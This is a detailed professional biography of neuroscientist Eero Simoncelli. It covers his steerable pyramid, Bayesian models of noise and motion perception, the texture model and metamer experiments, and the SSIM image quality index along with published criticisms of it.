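# Eero Simoncelli: a professional biography

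## From physics to image representation: Harvard, MIT and Pennsylvania, 1982 to 1996

Eero Simoncelli is an American computational neuroscientist who studies how brains and machines represent images. He is the first director of the Center for Computational Neuroscience at the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's research institute in New York, and a professor of neural science, mathematics, data science and psychology at New York University, according to the Simons Foundation's *Eero P. Simoncelli*. He came to the subject through physics and electrical engineering.

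### Education and first laboratories

Simoncelli traces his interest in the brain to an issue of *Scientific American* he read in ninth grade. At Harvard, according to Growing Up in Science's *Eero Simoncelli* (2018), he signed up for introductory biology but dropped it after two weeks, disappointed that it was mostly memorizing names. Psychology did not seem physical enough and mathematics seemed too abstract, so he settled on physics and graduated summa cum laude in 1984. According to his CV, New York University's *Eero P. Simoncelli*, he was also a research assistant to Thomas McMahon in the Division of Applied Sciences for his last two years there, studying the fluid dynamics of splashing water droplets.

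He also worked in a laboratory that studied reward in rats, though his accounts differ on when. In Growing Up in Science, he described a summer job before college in Randy Gallistel's laboratory, where he implanted electrodes and measured how strongly the animals wanted a simulated reward. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he said he worked on reward pathways as a physics undergraduate. He may have worked in two such laboratories, or in one that he dated differently.

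Simoncelli went to King's College, Cambridge, to study mathematics on a Knox Fellowship, which Harvard gives for graduate study in the United Kingdom. He interrupted his studies during the first year and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories from January to September 1985, in a job that Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, helped him find. He worked with Alan Gelperin, John Hopfield and David Tank on neural networks for the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) and on a simulation of the behavior of *Limax maximus*, a garden slug. He then returned to Cambridge and finished his certificate in 1986.

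That summer, Simoncelli began working on image representation and coding with Edward Adelson, Peter Burt and Jim Bergen at RCA's David Sarnoff Research Center. Adelson was forming a research group at the MIT Media Laboratory, and Simoncelli joined in January 1987 as its only member. He enrolled in electrical engineering and computer science because he wanted to understand the brain as a signal-processing engine, according to the Minerva Foundation's 2016 profile.

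Simoncelli's early years with Adelson went well, and he earned a master's degree in 1988. He then lost his direction and confidence and took a leave. From January to September 1989, he designed and wrote a securities-analysis system for Fidelity Investments. The job paid off student loans and, by his own account, reminded him of the joys of academic freedom. He spent the summers of 1990 and 1991 at NASA's Ames Research Center, working on motion perception with David Heeger and Andrew Watson.

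### Filters, steering and the steerable pyramid

In this work, a filter is a fixed pattern of weights that a program applies at every position of an image to measure one feature. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 on three neighboring pixels in a row gives a response of 40 when their brightnesses are 10, 10 and 50, and zero when their brightnesses are equal. This filter is a crude horizontal derivative, since it measures how fast brightness changes from left to right. Rotating it 90 degrees gives a vertical one.

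A small filter detects only small features, but one can use it to detect larger ones by blurring the image, keeping every second pixel in each direction, and filtering again, repeating until little of the image is left. The collected responses form a multiscale representation, which describes the image at several sizes, from fine detail to coarse shape. Burt and Adelson had built an influential one in 1983, the Laplacian pyramid, but its filters did not separate features by orientation.

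Edges in photographs run at every angle, and a separate filter for each angle would be expensive. Steering avoids the expense. Write R(0°) for the response of the horizontal derivative at some point and R(90°) for the vertical one. The response of a derivative filter turned to any angle θ is then

R(θ) = cos θ · R(0°) + sin θ · R(90°).

At 30 degrees the weights are 0.866 and 0.5. If the two filters give 10 and 4, the filter at 30 degrees would give 8.66 + 2 = 10.66, so there is no need to run it. The formula is exact when the underlying blur is circular, as with a Gaussian.

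This was already well known for simple derivatives. Adelson and William Freeman, who shared an office with Simoncelli, developed the general theory. *The design and use of steerable filters* (Freeman and Adelson, 1991) showed how to build filters at any orientation from a few basis filters. *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure* (Freeman, 1992) explains how many are necessary. The number depends on the frequencies of the sine waves that describe how the filter's weights vary around a circle centered on it. A simple derivative varies as a single cosine and needs two basis filters, while a more sharply tuned filter that varies as the cube of the cosine contains two frequencies and needs four.

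Simoncelli's own specialty at that time was wavelets, the other family of multiscale representations. Orthogonal wavelets describe an image compactly, with exactly as many numbers (coefficients) as it has pixels. His master's thesis was about orthogonal transforms of this kind. Four years later he was lead author of a paper on the main defect of orthogonal wavelets. His New York University web page *The Steerable Pyramid* lists the paper with the alternative title "What's Wrong with Orthonormal Wavelets".

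Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) demonstrated the defect in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* with a one-dimensional signal that matched one wavelet exactly, so that a single coefficient described it and all the others were zero. When they moved the signal one sample to the right, the coefficients spread over all three frequency bands, although only its position had changed. This happens because each band keeps too few samples to determine its own content. The resulting errors, called aliasing, cancel when all the bands are recombined unaltered, so they are acceptable in compression, but they cause problems for anyone who wants to read or alter one band by itself.

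Their remedy was a property they named shiftability. A representation is shiftable in position if the samples in a band are enough to compute the filter's response at any point between them. The paper's main theoretical point is that the same mathematics describes steering, with angle in place of position, so steerable filters are shiftable in orientation. They also found that no representation can thin out its samples in both position and scale and still be shiftable in both.

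The steerable pyramid covers only position and orientation. At each level it applies four oriented filters and keeps every response, then halves the width and height of the blurred remainder and repeats. Four full-size sets of responses, plus four at a quarter of the size, four at a sixteenth and so on, total 16/3 times the number of pixels, or about 1.4 million numbers for a 512 by 512 image. In return, an edge gives the same total response at any angle, and the same filters decompose and reconstruct the image, so changing one coefficient affects the image only at that coefficient's position and scale.

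Simoncelli and colleagues tried the pyramid on stereo vision, where a program must find how far each point shifts between a left and a right view. On a pair of random-dot images with a central rectangle displaced by one pixel, the pyramid recovered the depth map well and a wavelet band did badly. They also used the pyramid to remove noise from a picture, raising its signal-to-noise ratio from 12.42 decibels to 23.0. The Wiener filter, the classical method, reached 19.24, leaving more than twice as much error power. However, they reported this comparison for only one picture and had chosen their own method's thresholds to keep the error small.

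Records only partly show how Simoncelli, Freeman, Adelson and Heeger divided the work. Steering came from Freeman and Adelson, and the pyramid idea goes back to Burt and Adelson. The influence of Heeger, then at NASA Ames and Stanford, is easier to see in the work on motion. Freeman, who shared an office with Simoncelli, thanked him in his thesis for teaching him what he knew about wavelets. In his own thesis, Simoncelli thanked Freeman for teaching him about steerable filters.

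Three years later, in *The Steerable Pyramid*, Simoncelli and Freeman (1995) gave the design its lasting form, which allows any number of orientations, k. They also put the code on a public server. They compared the design with the alternatives roughly as follows:

| | Laplacian pyramid | Orthogonal wavelets | Steerable pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients per pixel | 4/3 | 1 | 4k/3 |
| Same filters rebuild the image | no | yes | yes |
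| Aliasing within bands | perhaps | yes | no |
| Bands that are rotated copies | no | only on a hexagonal grid | yes |

With k = 1, the pyramid can replace the Laplacian one, and with k = 2, it computes the two derivatives in the steering formula at every scale. Simoncelli and Freeman openly acknowledged the drawback shown in the top row.

### The thesis on visual motion

Simoncelli's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation and Analysis of Visual Motion* (1993), applied filters to moving images. In it, he set out to show that it is a mistake to describe the motion in each small patch of a video with a single speed and direction, as programs that analyze motion usually do.

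When a plain square slides across a screen, the changes in brightness at a corner fit only one velocity. Along a side, they show the motion across the edge but not along it, so a line of velocities fits. In the middle of the square nothing changes, and any velocity fits. If f_x, f_y and f_t are the rates at which brightness changes across the image, down it and over time, then f_x·v_x + f_y·v_y + f_t = 0, which is one equation with two unknowns, v_x and v_y. A patch of an image may also contain two motions at once, as where a person passes in front of a wall or a reflection slides over glass, and then no single velocity is right.

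Simoncelli first showed that many of the standard algorithms for estimating motion performed nearly the same computation and failed in the same situations, though their inventors had started from different ideas. He then replaced the single velocity estimate at each point with a distribution over all velocities, which is higher for velocities that better fit the measurements. In the simpler version the distribution is Gaussian. For a moving square, it is narrow at a corner, elongated along a side and broad in the middle. In a more elaborate version, the distribution can have two peaks. This version detected two motions at occlusion boundaries and in transparent patterns, but he tested it only on simple synthetic images.

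In the last chapter, Simoncelli applied the same model to human vision. When two striped gratings slide over each other, people often see one plaid moving in one direction. Geometry determines what that direction should be, but Stone, Watson and Mulligan had found that viewers see it shifted toward the motion of the grating with the higher contrast. The model has the same bias because a faint grating gives a less certain measurement, which the model gives less weight. With two constants fitted to some of the data, the model's results were close to human judgments across changes of contrast, angle and speed. It did not reproduce the cases in which viewers saw the motion shifted toward the fainter grating, and Simoncelli had to change both constants to match a separate experiment on perceived speed. He also made a looser comparison with neurons, mapping the model's two stages onto two areas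 of the visual cortex, V1 and MT, and matching response curves that other laboratories had recorded there.

One set of equations served as a video algorithm, an explanation of a perceptual illusion and a rough model of a brain circuit. This is why Simoncelli later told the Minerva Foundation that the experience "became a prototype for the kind of work I wanted to do".

### Pennsylvania and the idea of a prior

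Simoncelli taught his first class at the University of Pennsylvania three days after he defended his thesis. He was an assistant professor of computer and information science and a member of the General Robotics and Active Sensory Perception (GRASP) Laboratory, and he worked on both computer vision and biological vision. According to Growing Up in Science, he floundered for the first two years, with no grants, no publications, diffuse plans and a heavy teaching load. This is a little harsh, since he had a conference paper on derivative filters in November 1994, but he did publish more in 1995. Besides the pyramid paper, he and Hany Farid wrote *Steerable Wedge Filters* (1995), which addresses a weakness of the usual steerable filters. Their responses repeat every 180 degrees, so they are the same whichever side of a point a line stops on. With Anestis Karasaridis he wrote *A Filter Design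 Technique for Steerable Pyramid Image Transforms*.

The work from these years that points furthest ahead is a four-page paper on noise. Simoncelli and Adelson (1996), in *Noise Removal via Bayesian Wavelet Coring*, started from a single filter response. The camera delivers y = x + n, where x is the true response and n is noise, and one wants x. The measurement cannot settle the matter, because a large x with a little noise and a small x with a lot of noise can give the same y. One also has to know which values of x are likely before measuring anything. A probability distribution that holds this knowledge is a prior. (One of the two constants in the plaid model had been the variance of a prior on velocity.)

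If the prior is Gaussian with variance S and the noise is Gaussian with variance N, the best estimate, in the sense of least average squared error, is

x̂ = S / (S + N) · y.

The true value of a noisy filter response can be estimated by multiplying the response by the fraction of its variance that is not noise. If the noise has variance 1, a response whose true values have variance 9 is multiplied by 0.9, and one whose true values have variance 1 is multiplied by 0.5. The Wiener filter applies this rule to the frequencies of an image.

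The rule shrinks large and small responses from a given filter by the same fraction, which is wrong for photographs. Most of a photograph is smooth, so most responses are near zero, but an occasional edge produces a very large one. Kurtosis, a measure of this kind of shape, is 3 for a Gaussian distribution. Simoncelli and Adelson measured a kurtosis of 9.8 in one band of a test picture known as "Einstein" and 2.9 in the same band of pure noise.

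An exaggerated example shows the difference. Suppose that nine responses in ten are truly zero, and the tenth comes from a Gaussian of variance 90. The overall variance is still 9, so the Gaussian rule would still multiply every measurement by 0.9. But with this prior and noise of variance 1, small measurements are almost surely noise and large ones almost surely edges, so the best estimate is about 0.02 for a measurement of 1, about 1.5 for a measurement of 3, and about 9.9 for a measurement of 10.

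Engineers already did something like this. They called it coring, and most consumer video recorders had a simple version, with a threshold that somebody had chosen by trial. The noise removal in the 1992 paper had hand-set thresholds too. What Simoncelli and Adelson added was a derivation: the shape of the curve follows from the prior, and one can estimate the prior from the noisy picture itself. They used a family of peaked distributions proportional to exp(−|x/s|^p), where s sets the width and p the sharpness of the peak. Given the noise level, two averages over the noisy responses, of their squares and of their fourth powers, are enough to find both numbers. A Gaussian would have p = 2. Photographs typically gave values between 0.5 and 1. (An earlier version of the technique is in a 1991 MIT bachelor's thesis that the two men supervised.)

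They tested the method with a steerable pyramid, again on a single picture (Einstein), at three levels of noise. Starting from 9.00 decibels, it reached 13.82, compared with 11.88 for a Wiener filter on the same pyramid. Its advantage was between 1.7 and 1.9 decibels at all three levels. A version given the statistics of the clean picture did less than 0.1 decibels better, so the two-number prior lost almost nothing. The margin over the Wiener filter is smaller than in 1992, but the comparison is fairer because both methods now used only the noisy picture and a known noise level.

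The method also treats each response as independent of its neighbors. But an edge runs through many positions and shows up at several scales, so a large response in one place makes others nearby more likely. Simoncelli and Adelson named these joint statistics as the next thing to model. They presented the paper in Lausanne in September 1996. That same month, Simoncelli moved to New York University, where Tony Movshon and Mike Landy had persuaded him to apply.

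## New York University and the Howard Hughes years: statistical models of images and neurons, 1996 to 2020

Simoncelli joined NYU's Center for Neural Science as an assistant professor of neural science and mathematics. According to Growing Up in Science, the move seemed risky to him because he was leaving an engineering department for a science department, and his home city of Philadelphia for New York. But it also brought him near colleagues who could test his models on human observers and animals, such as Landy, who studied human perception, and Movshon, who recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. He belonged to NYU's Sloan-Swartz Center for Theoretical Visual Neuroscience, according to the Minerva Foundation.

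According to his New York University CV, he became an associate professor in 1999, a full professor in 2007 and a Silver Professor (a named chair) in 2015. His mathematics post was in the university's Courant Institute. He later added appointments in psychology and data science.

### The Howard Hughes appointment

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) named Simoncelli an investigator on May 8, 2000, one of 12 chosen through a new program in computational biology. The institute named 48 new investigators that day, adding to its existing 305, according to MIT News' *Three named as new HHMI investigators* (2000). It expected to spend $500,000 to $1 million a year on each.

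HHMI's motto is "people, not projects". It employs scientists, who keep their university professorships and laboratories and can change problems without writing a new proposal. By contrast, an R01, the standard grant of the US National Institutes of Health, pays for work that the applicant has described in advance. Simoncelli and Movshon held one from 2013 to 2021 for a three-part study of one visual area. Simoncelli stayed with HHMI until August 2020, the month before he took up his post at the Flatiron Institute.

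### Regularities in photographs

At NYU, Simoncelli studied how the responses of neighboring filters depend on one another, a problem his 1996 paper on noise had left open. Two filters' responses can be uncorrelated and still depend closely on each other. Suppose two filters give the pairs (5, 5), (5, −5), (−5, 5) and (−5, −5) at four places where an image has some feature, and (0, 0) at four places where it is blank. The average product of the responses is zero, so they are uncorrelated. But where one response is large in magnitude, the other is too. The average product of their magnitudes is 12.5, twice the 6.25 expected if they were independent.

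Simoncelli and his colleagues found that in photographs, the variance of one filter's response grows with the square of a neighboring filter's response. If the neighbor's response doubles, the range of likely values for the first filter's response also doubles, though its sign may remain unpredictable. Edges are the main cause of this relationship, as he and Adelson had noted in 1996.

He also asked whether nervous systems take advantage of such regularities. If they do, a sensory system with limited resources should devote most of them to the signals it encounters most often. The Minerva Foundation cites a 2014 study in which he found that more cells process the more common stimuli and that perception is sharper for them. For example, people perceive vertical and horizontal contours more sharply than oblique ones, which are less common.

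### The texture model

The fullest use of these statistics was a model of visual texture, which includes images of bark, gravel or woven cloth, where similar elements repeat with some randomness. The psychologist Bela Julesz had proposed that any two textures look the same if they share a certain set of statistics. He first thought that statistics of pairs of pixels would be enough, but he and his colleagues then constructed textures that had the same statistics for pairs, and even for triplets, and still looked plainly different.

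Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, kept Julesz's idea but replaced pixels with the responses of a steerable pyramid, with four scales and four orientations. Javier Portilla was at NYU with support from a Spanish government fellowship. Their model describes any grayscale texture with the same 710 numbers:

| Statistics | How many | What they capture |
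|---|---|---|
| Distribution of brightness, in the image and in blurred copies | 17 | Balance of light and dark |
| Correlations between nearby points in the blurred copies | 125 | Repetition and long stripes |
| Correlations between magnitudes of filter responses | 472 | Edges, bars and corners |
| Phase relations between neighboring scales | 96 | Lines as opposed to edges, and shading |

The phase statistics were new. Portilla and Simoncelli used pairs of filters, one symmetric and one antisymmetric, so that each response has a phase as well as a magnitude. The phase is 0 degrees on a white line, 180 degrees on a dark line, and plus or minus 90 degrees on an edge, depending on which side is brighter. Phase changes with distance from a feature twice as fast at a fine scale as at the next coarser one, so they doubled the coarse phase before comparing the two.

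To see what the 710 numbers capture, Portilla and Simoncelli measured them on a photograph and then made a new image with the same values. They started from random noise and computed its pyramid. Working from coarse scales to fine, they adjusted the responses until each group of statistics was right, rebuilt the image, corrected its pixel brightnesses and began again. Each adjustment changes the image x as little as possible. If φ(x) is the current value of a statistic and c is the value in the photograph, the new image is

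x′ = x + λ∇φ(x),

where the gradient ∇φ(x) is the direction in which the statistic changes fastest, and λ is the step size that makes φ(x′) equal to c. For a variance, this amounts to multiplying by a constant. A set of responses with variance 4 that should have variance 9 is multiplied by 1.5.

Correcting one statistic disturbs others, so the procedure has to repeat. Portilla and Simoncelli could not prove that it converges, but it converged in about 50 rounds for the hundreds of textures they tried. A 256 by 256 image took about 20 minutes on a computer of the time. Each new sample of noise gives a different image with the same statistics.

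To choose the statistics, Portilla and Simoncelli began with correlations alone, synthesized a large library of textures, and added a statistic for whatever feature was missing from the worst results. They then checked that every older group of statistics was still necessary. Without the magnitude correlations, points of high contrast no longer lined up into edges. Without the phase statistics, textures looked flatter and lost the detail of their shadows. With all four groups, the model could reproduce both textures in a pair that Julesz had used against his own conjecture.

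With this method, a single synthetic image that looks wrong shows that the set of statistics is incomplete, but one that looks right shows only that the statistics are enough for that texture. Portilla and Simoncelli also judged the results informally, by eye.

### Tests on observers

In 2011, Simoncelli and Jeremy Freeman, an NYU graduate student (not the William Freeman of steerable filters), published a more formal test. They extended the model from uniform textures to whole scenes by computing the statistics separately in many overlapping regions. The regions grow in proportion to their distance from the center of gaze, as do neurons' receptive fields, the parts of the scene that affect their responses. With a scaling of 0.5, a region centered 10 degrees from the center of gaze is 5 degrees wide. The resulting images are nearly perfect where the viewer is looking and badly scrambled toward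 the edges.

If the brain keeps only these statistics, two images that share them should look identical to a viewer who keeps looking at the center. Such pairs are called metamers, a term from color vision, where different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same color. Four observers saw two synthetic images for a fifth of a second each, then a third identical to one of them, and said which it matched. Freeman and Simoncelli looked for the largest scaling at which observers could only guess.

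This critical scaling averaged 0.48. In recordings from monkeys, the ratio of receptive field size to distance from the center of gaze averages about 0.21 in the first visual area of the cortex (V1), 0.46 in the second (V2) and 0.84 in a later area (V4), so the result pointed to V2. A simpler model, which averaged only the energy of the filter responses, gave 0.26, close to the figure for V1. Showing the images for twice as long, or telling observers where to attend, generally improved their scores but did not measurably change the critical scaling.

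However, the observers had never compared a synthetic image with the original photograph. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this could make the test too easy to pass, since two samples of white noise, for example, look alike even though neither looks like a landscape. They ran Freeman and Simoncelli's code on 20 photographs and asked observers to pick the odd one out of three images. When the original was among the three, observers could easily find the odd one at a scaling of 0.5. The critical scaling was 0.36 for photographs made up mostly of texture, such as grass or fur, and 0.22 for those with faces, buildings and long edges. Some scenes were easy to tell from their synthetic versions even at 0.25, the smallest scaling that Wallis and colleagues could generate. They suggested that a model of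 appearance also has to account for how people divide a scene into objects and surfaces.

Simoncelli's group returned to the question in Broderick, Rufo and colleagues' *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (2026), using simpler models that match only local brightness or local energy. For the energy model, the critical scaling was about 0.25 when observers compared two synthetic images, but 0.065 when they compared a synthetic image with the original photograph. The researchers attribute this difference to starting the synthesis from noise, which produces images from only a small part of the set that matches the statistics. These images therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the original. When the researchers started from other photographs instead, the critical scaling for two synthetic images fell to 0.11, though only one observer, an author, did this part.

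The reply largely accepts the criticism of the 2011 comparison but disputes the role of image content. Broderick and colleagues found that some photographs were much easier than others to tell from their synthetic versions at large scalings, but that the critical scaling hardly varied. They did not retest the texture model, so the question remains open there. Their findings do make the close match between 0.48 and the receptive fields of V2 weaker evidence than it first seemed, because the number depends so much on which images observers compare.

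### Recordings from V2

Better evidence that V2 responds to these statistics comes from V2 itself. Physiologists had long struggled to say what V2 does, because its neurons respond to gratings, angles and curves much as V1 neurons do. In 2013, Jeremy Freeman, Corey Ziemba, Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon reported a clear difference between the two areas. They chose 15 texture photographs and synthesized two kinds of image from each. One kind matched all the photograph's statistics in the texture model. The other was noise with the same amount of detail at each scale and angle, but without the correlations that make up edges and other structure.

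They showed the images to 13 anesthetized macaques while recording from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its responses to texture and noise by the sum of the two. A neuron that fired 30 times a second to texture and 20 times to noise would score 0.2. The score was significantly above zero for 63 percent of V2 neurons but only 15 percent of V1 neurons. Differences in receptive field size did not explain the gap. In brain scans of three people, the effect was also weaker in V1 than in V2.

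The textures that drove V2 most strongly relative to noise also tended to be the easiest for people to distinguish from noise. Across the 15 textures, the correlation was 0.62 for V2 neurons and a nonsignificant 0.21 for V1 neurons. The team then collected judgments online from thousands of people on nearly 500 textures. The model's statistics predicted about 60 percent of the variation in people's sensitivity on textures held out of the fit, and the correlations of magnitude across scales contributed the most.

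None of this shows that individual V2 neurons calculate the statistics in the model, since other computations could produce the same preference for texture. In *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018) found that the preference was modest for small patches of texture and grew with their size, so it depends on more of the scene than the classical receptive field covers. In *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, another group built model V2 cells from such inputs and found that a weighted sum of them was enough to produce a preference for texture.

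### Reading the signals of the retina

Simoncelli also studied how groups of neurons carry information together. He worked with E. J. Chichilnisky's group at the Salk Institute and others on *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population* (Pillow, Shlens and colleagues, 2008). The paper analyzed recordings from 27 ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain. All 27 were parasol cells: 11 ON cells, which respond to increases in light, and 16 OFF cells, which respond to decreases. They came from a small piece of macaque retina, kept alive in a dish and stimulated with flickering random patterns. The recording included every parasol cell in that region, so the team could study a complete population.

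Nearby cells of the same type often fire at the same moment. To find out whether this matters, Pillow and colleagues modeled each cell's firing rate as

rate = exp(stimulus + own recent spikes + neighbors' recent spikes),

where each term is the output of a filter fitted to the data. Because of the exponential, the terms multiply the rate. In one ON cell, a spike in a neighboring ON cell briefly tripled it, so a rate of 20 spikes a second would rise to 60. The team also fitted a version without the neighbors' term.

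The versions with and without links between cells predicted a cell's average response to a repeated stimulus almost equally well. But only the version with links reproduced the synchronized firing in all 351 possible pairs of cells, and it better predicted the spikes on a single presentation. Some of the variation that looks random in one neuron is shared with its neighbors.

The team then worked backward from the spikes to the stimulus, using the same Bayesian approach as the noise-removal work. The model gave the probability of the observed spikes for each possible stimulus. Decoding with the links between cells recovered 20 percent more information about the stimulus than decoding without them, and 40 percent more than the best linear method. For isolated pairs of cells, the links added only about 10 percent, in line with earlier studies, so much of the benefit appears only in a whole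 population.

The 20 percent measures the information in the spikes, and the brain may not use all of it. The links in the model are statistical and could reflect shared noise as well as physical connections. The stimulus was random flicker, so natural scenes may require mechanisms the model leaves out, such as adaptation to contrast.

### Motion illusions

Simoncelli's doctoral thesis had explained one error in motion perception with a prior on velocity. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, extended the idea to a wide range of illusions. Most earlier explanations of how people combine two moving gratings used one of three rules: find the one velocity that fits both, average the two, or track a visible feature. Weiss and his colleagues replaced these rules with two assumptions, that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more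 common than fast ones. Under the rule for Gaussian priors from the noise-removal work, if the prior on velocity is centered on zero and has variance 9, a measured speed of 10 gives an estimate of 9 when the noise has variance 1, but only 5 when it has variance 9. Faint patterns, which are harder to measure, therefore appear to move more slowly. In a commentary, Wilson Geisler of the University of Texas wrote that many seemingly idiosyncratic illusions may be what one would expect from a rational perceptual system. However, researchers can choose both the prior and the noise level, which gives the theory some freedom to fit the data. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, refined the model so that it also had to account for how a person's judgments vary from trial to trial.

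### Students and postdocs

Several of Simoncelli's collaborators on this work later moved to other laboratories. Liam Paninski, a co-author of the retina study, finished his doctorate under Simoncelli in 2003 with a thesis on the neural coding problem. He began teaching in 2005 at Columbia University, where he is a professor of statistics and neuroscience. Jonathan Pillow, another former doctoral student, was at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London by the time the retina study appeared. HHMI helped fund both men's work on the study. Jeremy Freeman had moved to Janelia Farm, HHMI's research campus in Virginia, by 2013, and William Broderick, who led the later work on metamers, went to the Flatiron Institute. Zhou Wang's work with Simoncelli on measuring image quality led to the SSIM index.

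## Structural similarity, the Engineering Emmy and other honors

Anyone who compresses, transmits or repairs images needs to know how good the result looks. Asking people is slow and expensive, so engineers usually use a formula to compare the result with the original. For more than 50 years, their standard formula has been mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in the two images. They often convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is measured in decibels and is higher when the error is smaller.

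### What squared error misses

Squared error takes little computation, has no settings to adjust and is easy to minimize mathematically, but it often fails to match what people see. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, attributed these failures to assumptions in the formula. One is that the sign of an error does not matter. Adding 20 to every pixel of a photograph makes it slightly brighter, while adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting it from others at random makes it very grainy, yet the squared error is 400 in both cases. Another assumption is that all pixels matter equally, although the same noise is much easier to see on a face than in a patterned area.

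Zhou Wang began working on the problem as a graduate student of Alan Bovik, who directs the Laboratory for Image and Video Engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. Wang finished his doctorate in 2001. In 2002, he and Bovik published *A Universal Image Quality Index*, which proposed an index combining loss of correlation, change in brightness and change in contrast. They pointed out that the index contained no explicit model of human vision.

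Wang then joined Simoncelli's laboratory at New York University as a postdoctoral fellow. In his interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Simoncelli said they worked to improve the method using ideas about how the visual system represents images and new ways of testing it. They wrote up the result with Bovik and Hamid Sheikh, one of Bovik's doctoral students. HHMI paid for Simoncelli's and Wang's part of the work.

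Most researchers had tried to improve on squared error by weighting each error by how visible it is. Wang, Bovik and two colleagues (2004) questioned this approach in *Image Quality Assessment*. They argued that a visible change does not always reduce quality, and that the weights came from experiments with faint, simple patterns such as spots and gratings, so they might not hold for badly damaged photographs. They instead assumed that human vision is highly adapted to extract the structure of a scene, so a quality measure should track how much of that structure survives. For example, raising a photograph's contrast changes it visibly, but a simple formula can undo nearly all of the change, whereas blurring permanently destroys detail.

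### The SSIM formula

The Structural Similarity (SSIM) index compares a small patch x of the original image with the same patch y of the altered one:

SSIM = (2·μ_x·μ_y + C1)(2·σ_xy + C2) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)].

Here μ_x and μ_y are the mean brightnesses of the two patches, and σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance σ_xy is large when the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. The constants C1 and C2 keep the result stable in dark or flat patches, where the rest of the denominator is close to zero. For 8-bit images, whose pixels run from 0 to 255, the standard values are C1 = (0.01 × 255)² = 6.5 and C2 = (0.03 × 255)² = 58.5.

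The terms with μ compare brightness. The terms with σ compare contrast and pattern together, and can be split into a factor for each. The pattern factor is essentially the correlation between the patches. SSIM equals 1 only if the patches are identical, and it can be negative if one looks like a photographic negative of the other.

Take a patch with mean 100 and variance 400. Adding 10 to every pixel raises the mean to 110 and changes nothing else, so the σ terms cancel and

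SSIM = (2 × 100 × 110 + 6.5) / (100² + 110² + 6.5) = 0.995.

Now add independent noise of variance 100 instead. The mean stays at 100 and the covariance at 400, but the variance of the altered patch rises to 500, so

SSIM = (2 × 400 + 58.5) / (400 + 500 + 58.5) = 0.896.

| | Add 10 to every pixel | Add noise of variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 100 |
| Brightness factor | 0.995 | 1 |
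| Contrast factor | 1 | 0.994 |
| Pattern factor | 1 | 0.901 |
| SSIM | 0.995 | 0.896 |

A program repeats this calculation at every position, using an 11-by-11-pixel window that gives the most weight to the center. The average is the score for the whole image, and the local values form a map of the damage.

### The 2004 tests

Wang and his colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each producing a squared error of 210. SSIM was 0.990 for a brighter version and 0.917 for one with more contrast, both of which looked good. It was 0.775 for a version with scattered black and white specks, 0.705 for a blurred one and 0.695 for a heavily compressed one.

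They also tested the index by synthesizing images, much as Portilla and Simoncelli had tested their texture model. They added noise to a photograph until its squared error was 2,500, which gave an SSIM of 0.30. Then they changed the noisy image step by step to raise or lower SSIM while holding the squared error at 2,500. The image with the highest SSIM scored 0.93 and kept the local structure of the original very well. The one with the lowest scored −0.54, and light and dark were reversed in parts of it.

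The main test used human ratings. The team compressed 29 color photographs to various degrees with two common methods, JPEG and JPEG2000, which produced 344 images. At least 13 people, mostly male college students, rated each image on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". The team rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 100, fitted a curve from each measure's scores to the ratings, and compared the predictions, as Wang and colleagues reported:

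| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Average error, in points | Predictions off by more than two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.905 | 6.53 | 15.7% |
| Universal index (2002) | 0.866 | 7.76 | 18.9% |
| Sarnoff model | 0.956 | 4.66 | 6.4% |
| SSIM | 0.967 | 3.95 | 4.1% |

The 2002 index performed worse than PSNR. Its formula is SSIM without the two constants, and the team attributed its poor performance to its instability in nearly flat regions. SSIM performed only slightly better than the Sarnoff model, a commercial simulation of early vision, but is far simpler.

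However, the test covered only damage from compression. Later comparisons on other collections of rated images were less favorable to SSIM. On one collection, TID2013, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.727 for SSIM and 0.687 for PSNR, according to a 2020 paper that Simoncelli co-wrote.

### Criticisms

Several critics have argued that SSIM is closer to squared error than it looks. When two patches have the same mean brightness, the formula reduces to

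1 − SSIM = squared error / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2).

In the noise example, this is 100/958.5, or 0.104. Larkin (2015), in *Structural Similarity Index SSIMplified*, called the covariance term squared error "in disguise" and concluded that an error normalized this way is enough to explain SSIM's success. Because of the normalization, the same noise gives an SSIM of 0.37 in a perfectly flat patch and 0.97 in a busy one with variance 1,600, which fits the observation that noise is harder to see in patterned areas.

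*Understanding SSIM* (2020) collects cases in which the index does not match what people see. Brightness levels of 0 and 2 are hard to tell apart, but a pair of flat patches with those values has an SSIM of only 0.62, compared with more than 0.999 for levels of 128 and 130. Programs often convert color images to gray before computing SSIM, so two plainly different colors that convert to the same gray can score about 0.99. A fine checkerboard and its inverse can look identical from a normal distance, yet their SSIM is close to −1. Negative values can also make the result undefined in a popular variant that works at several scales, because it raises them to fractional powers. Some of these cases are artificial, but the paper includes photographs with similar problems, especially in dark regions.

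SSIM also requires the two images to line up exactly. In one of Wang and Bovik's examples, a portrait of Einstein shifted slightly to one side looks as good as the original but scores 0.404, well below the 0.641 for a blurred version.

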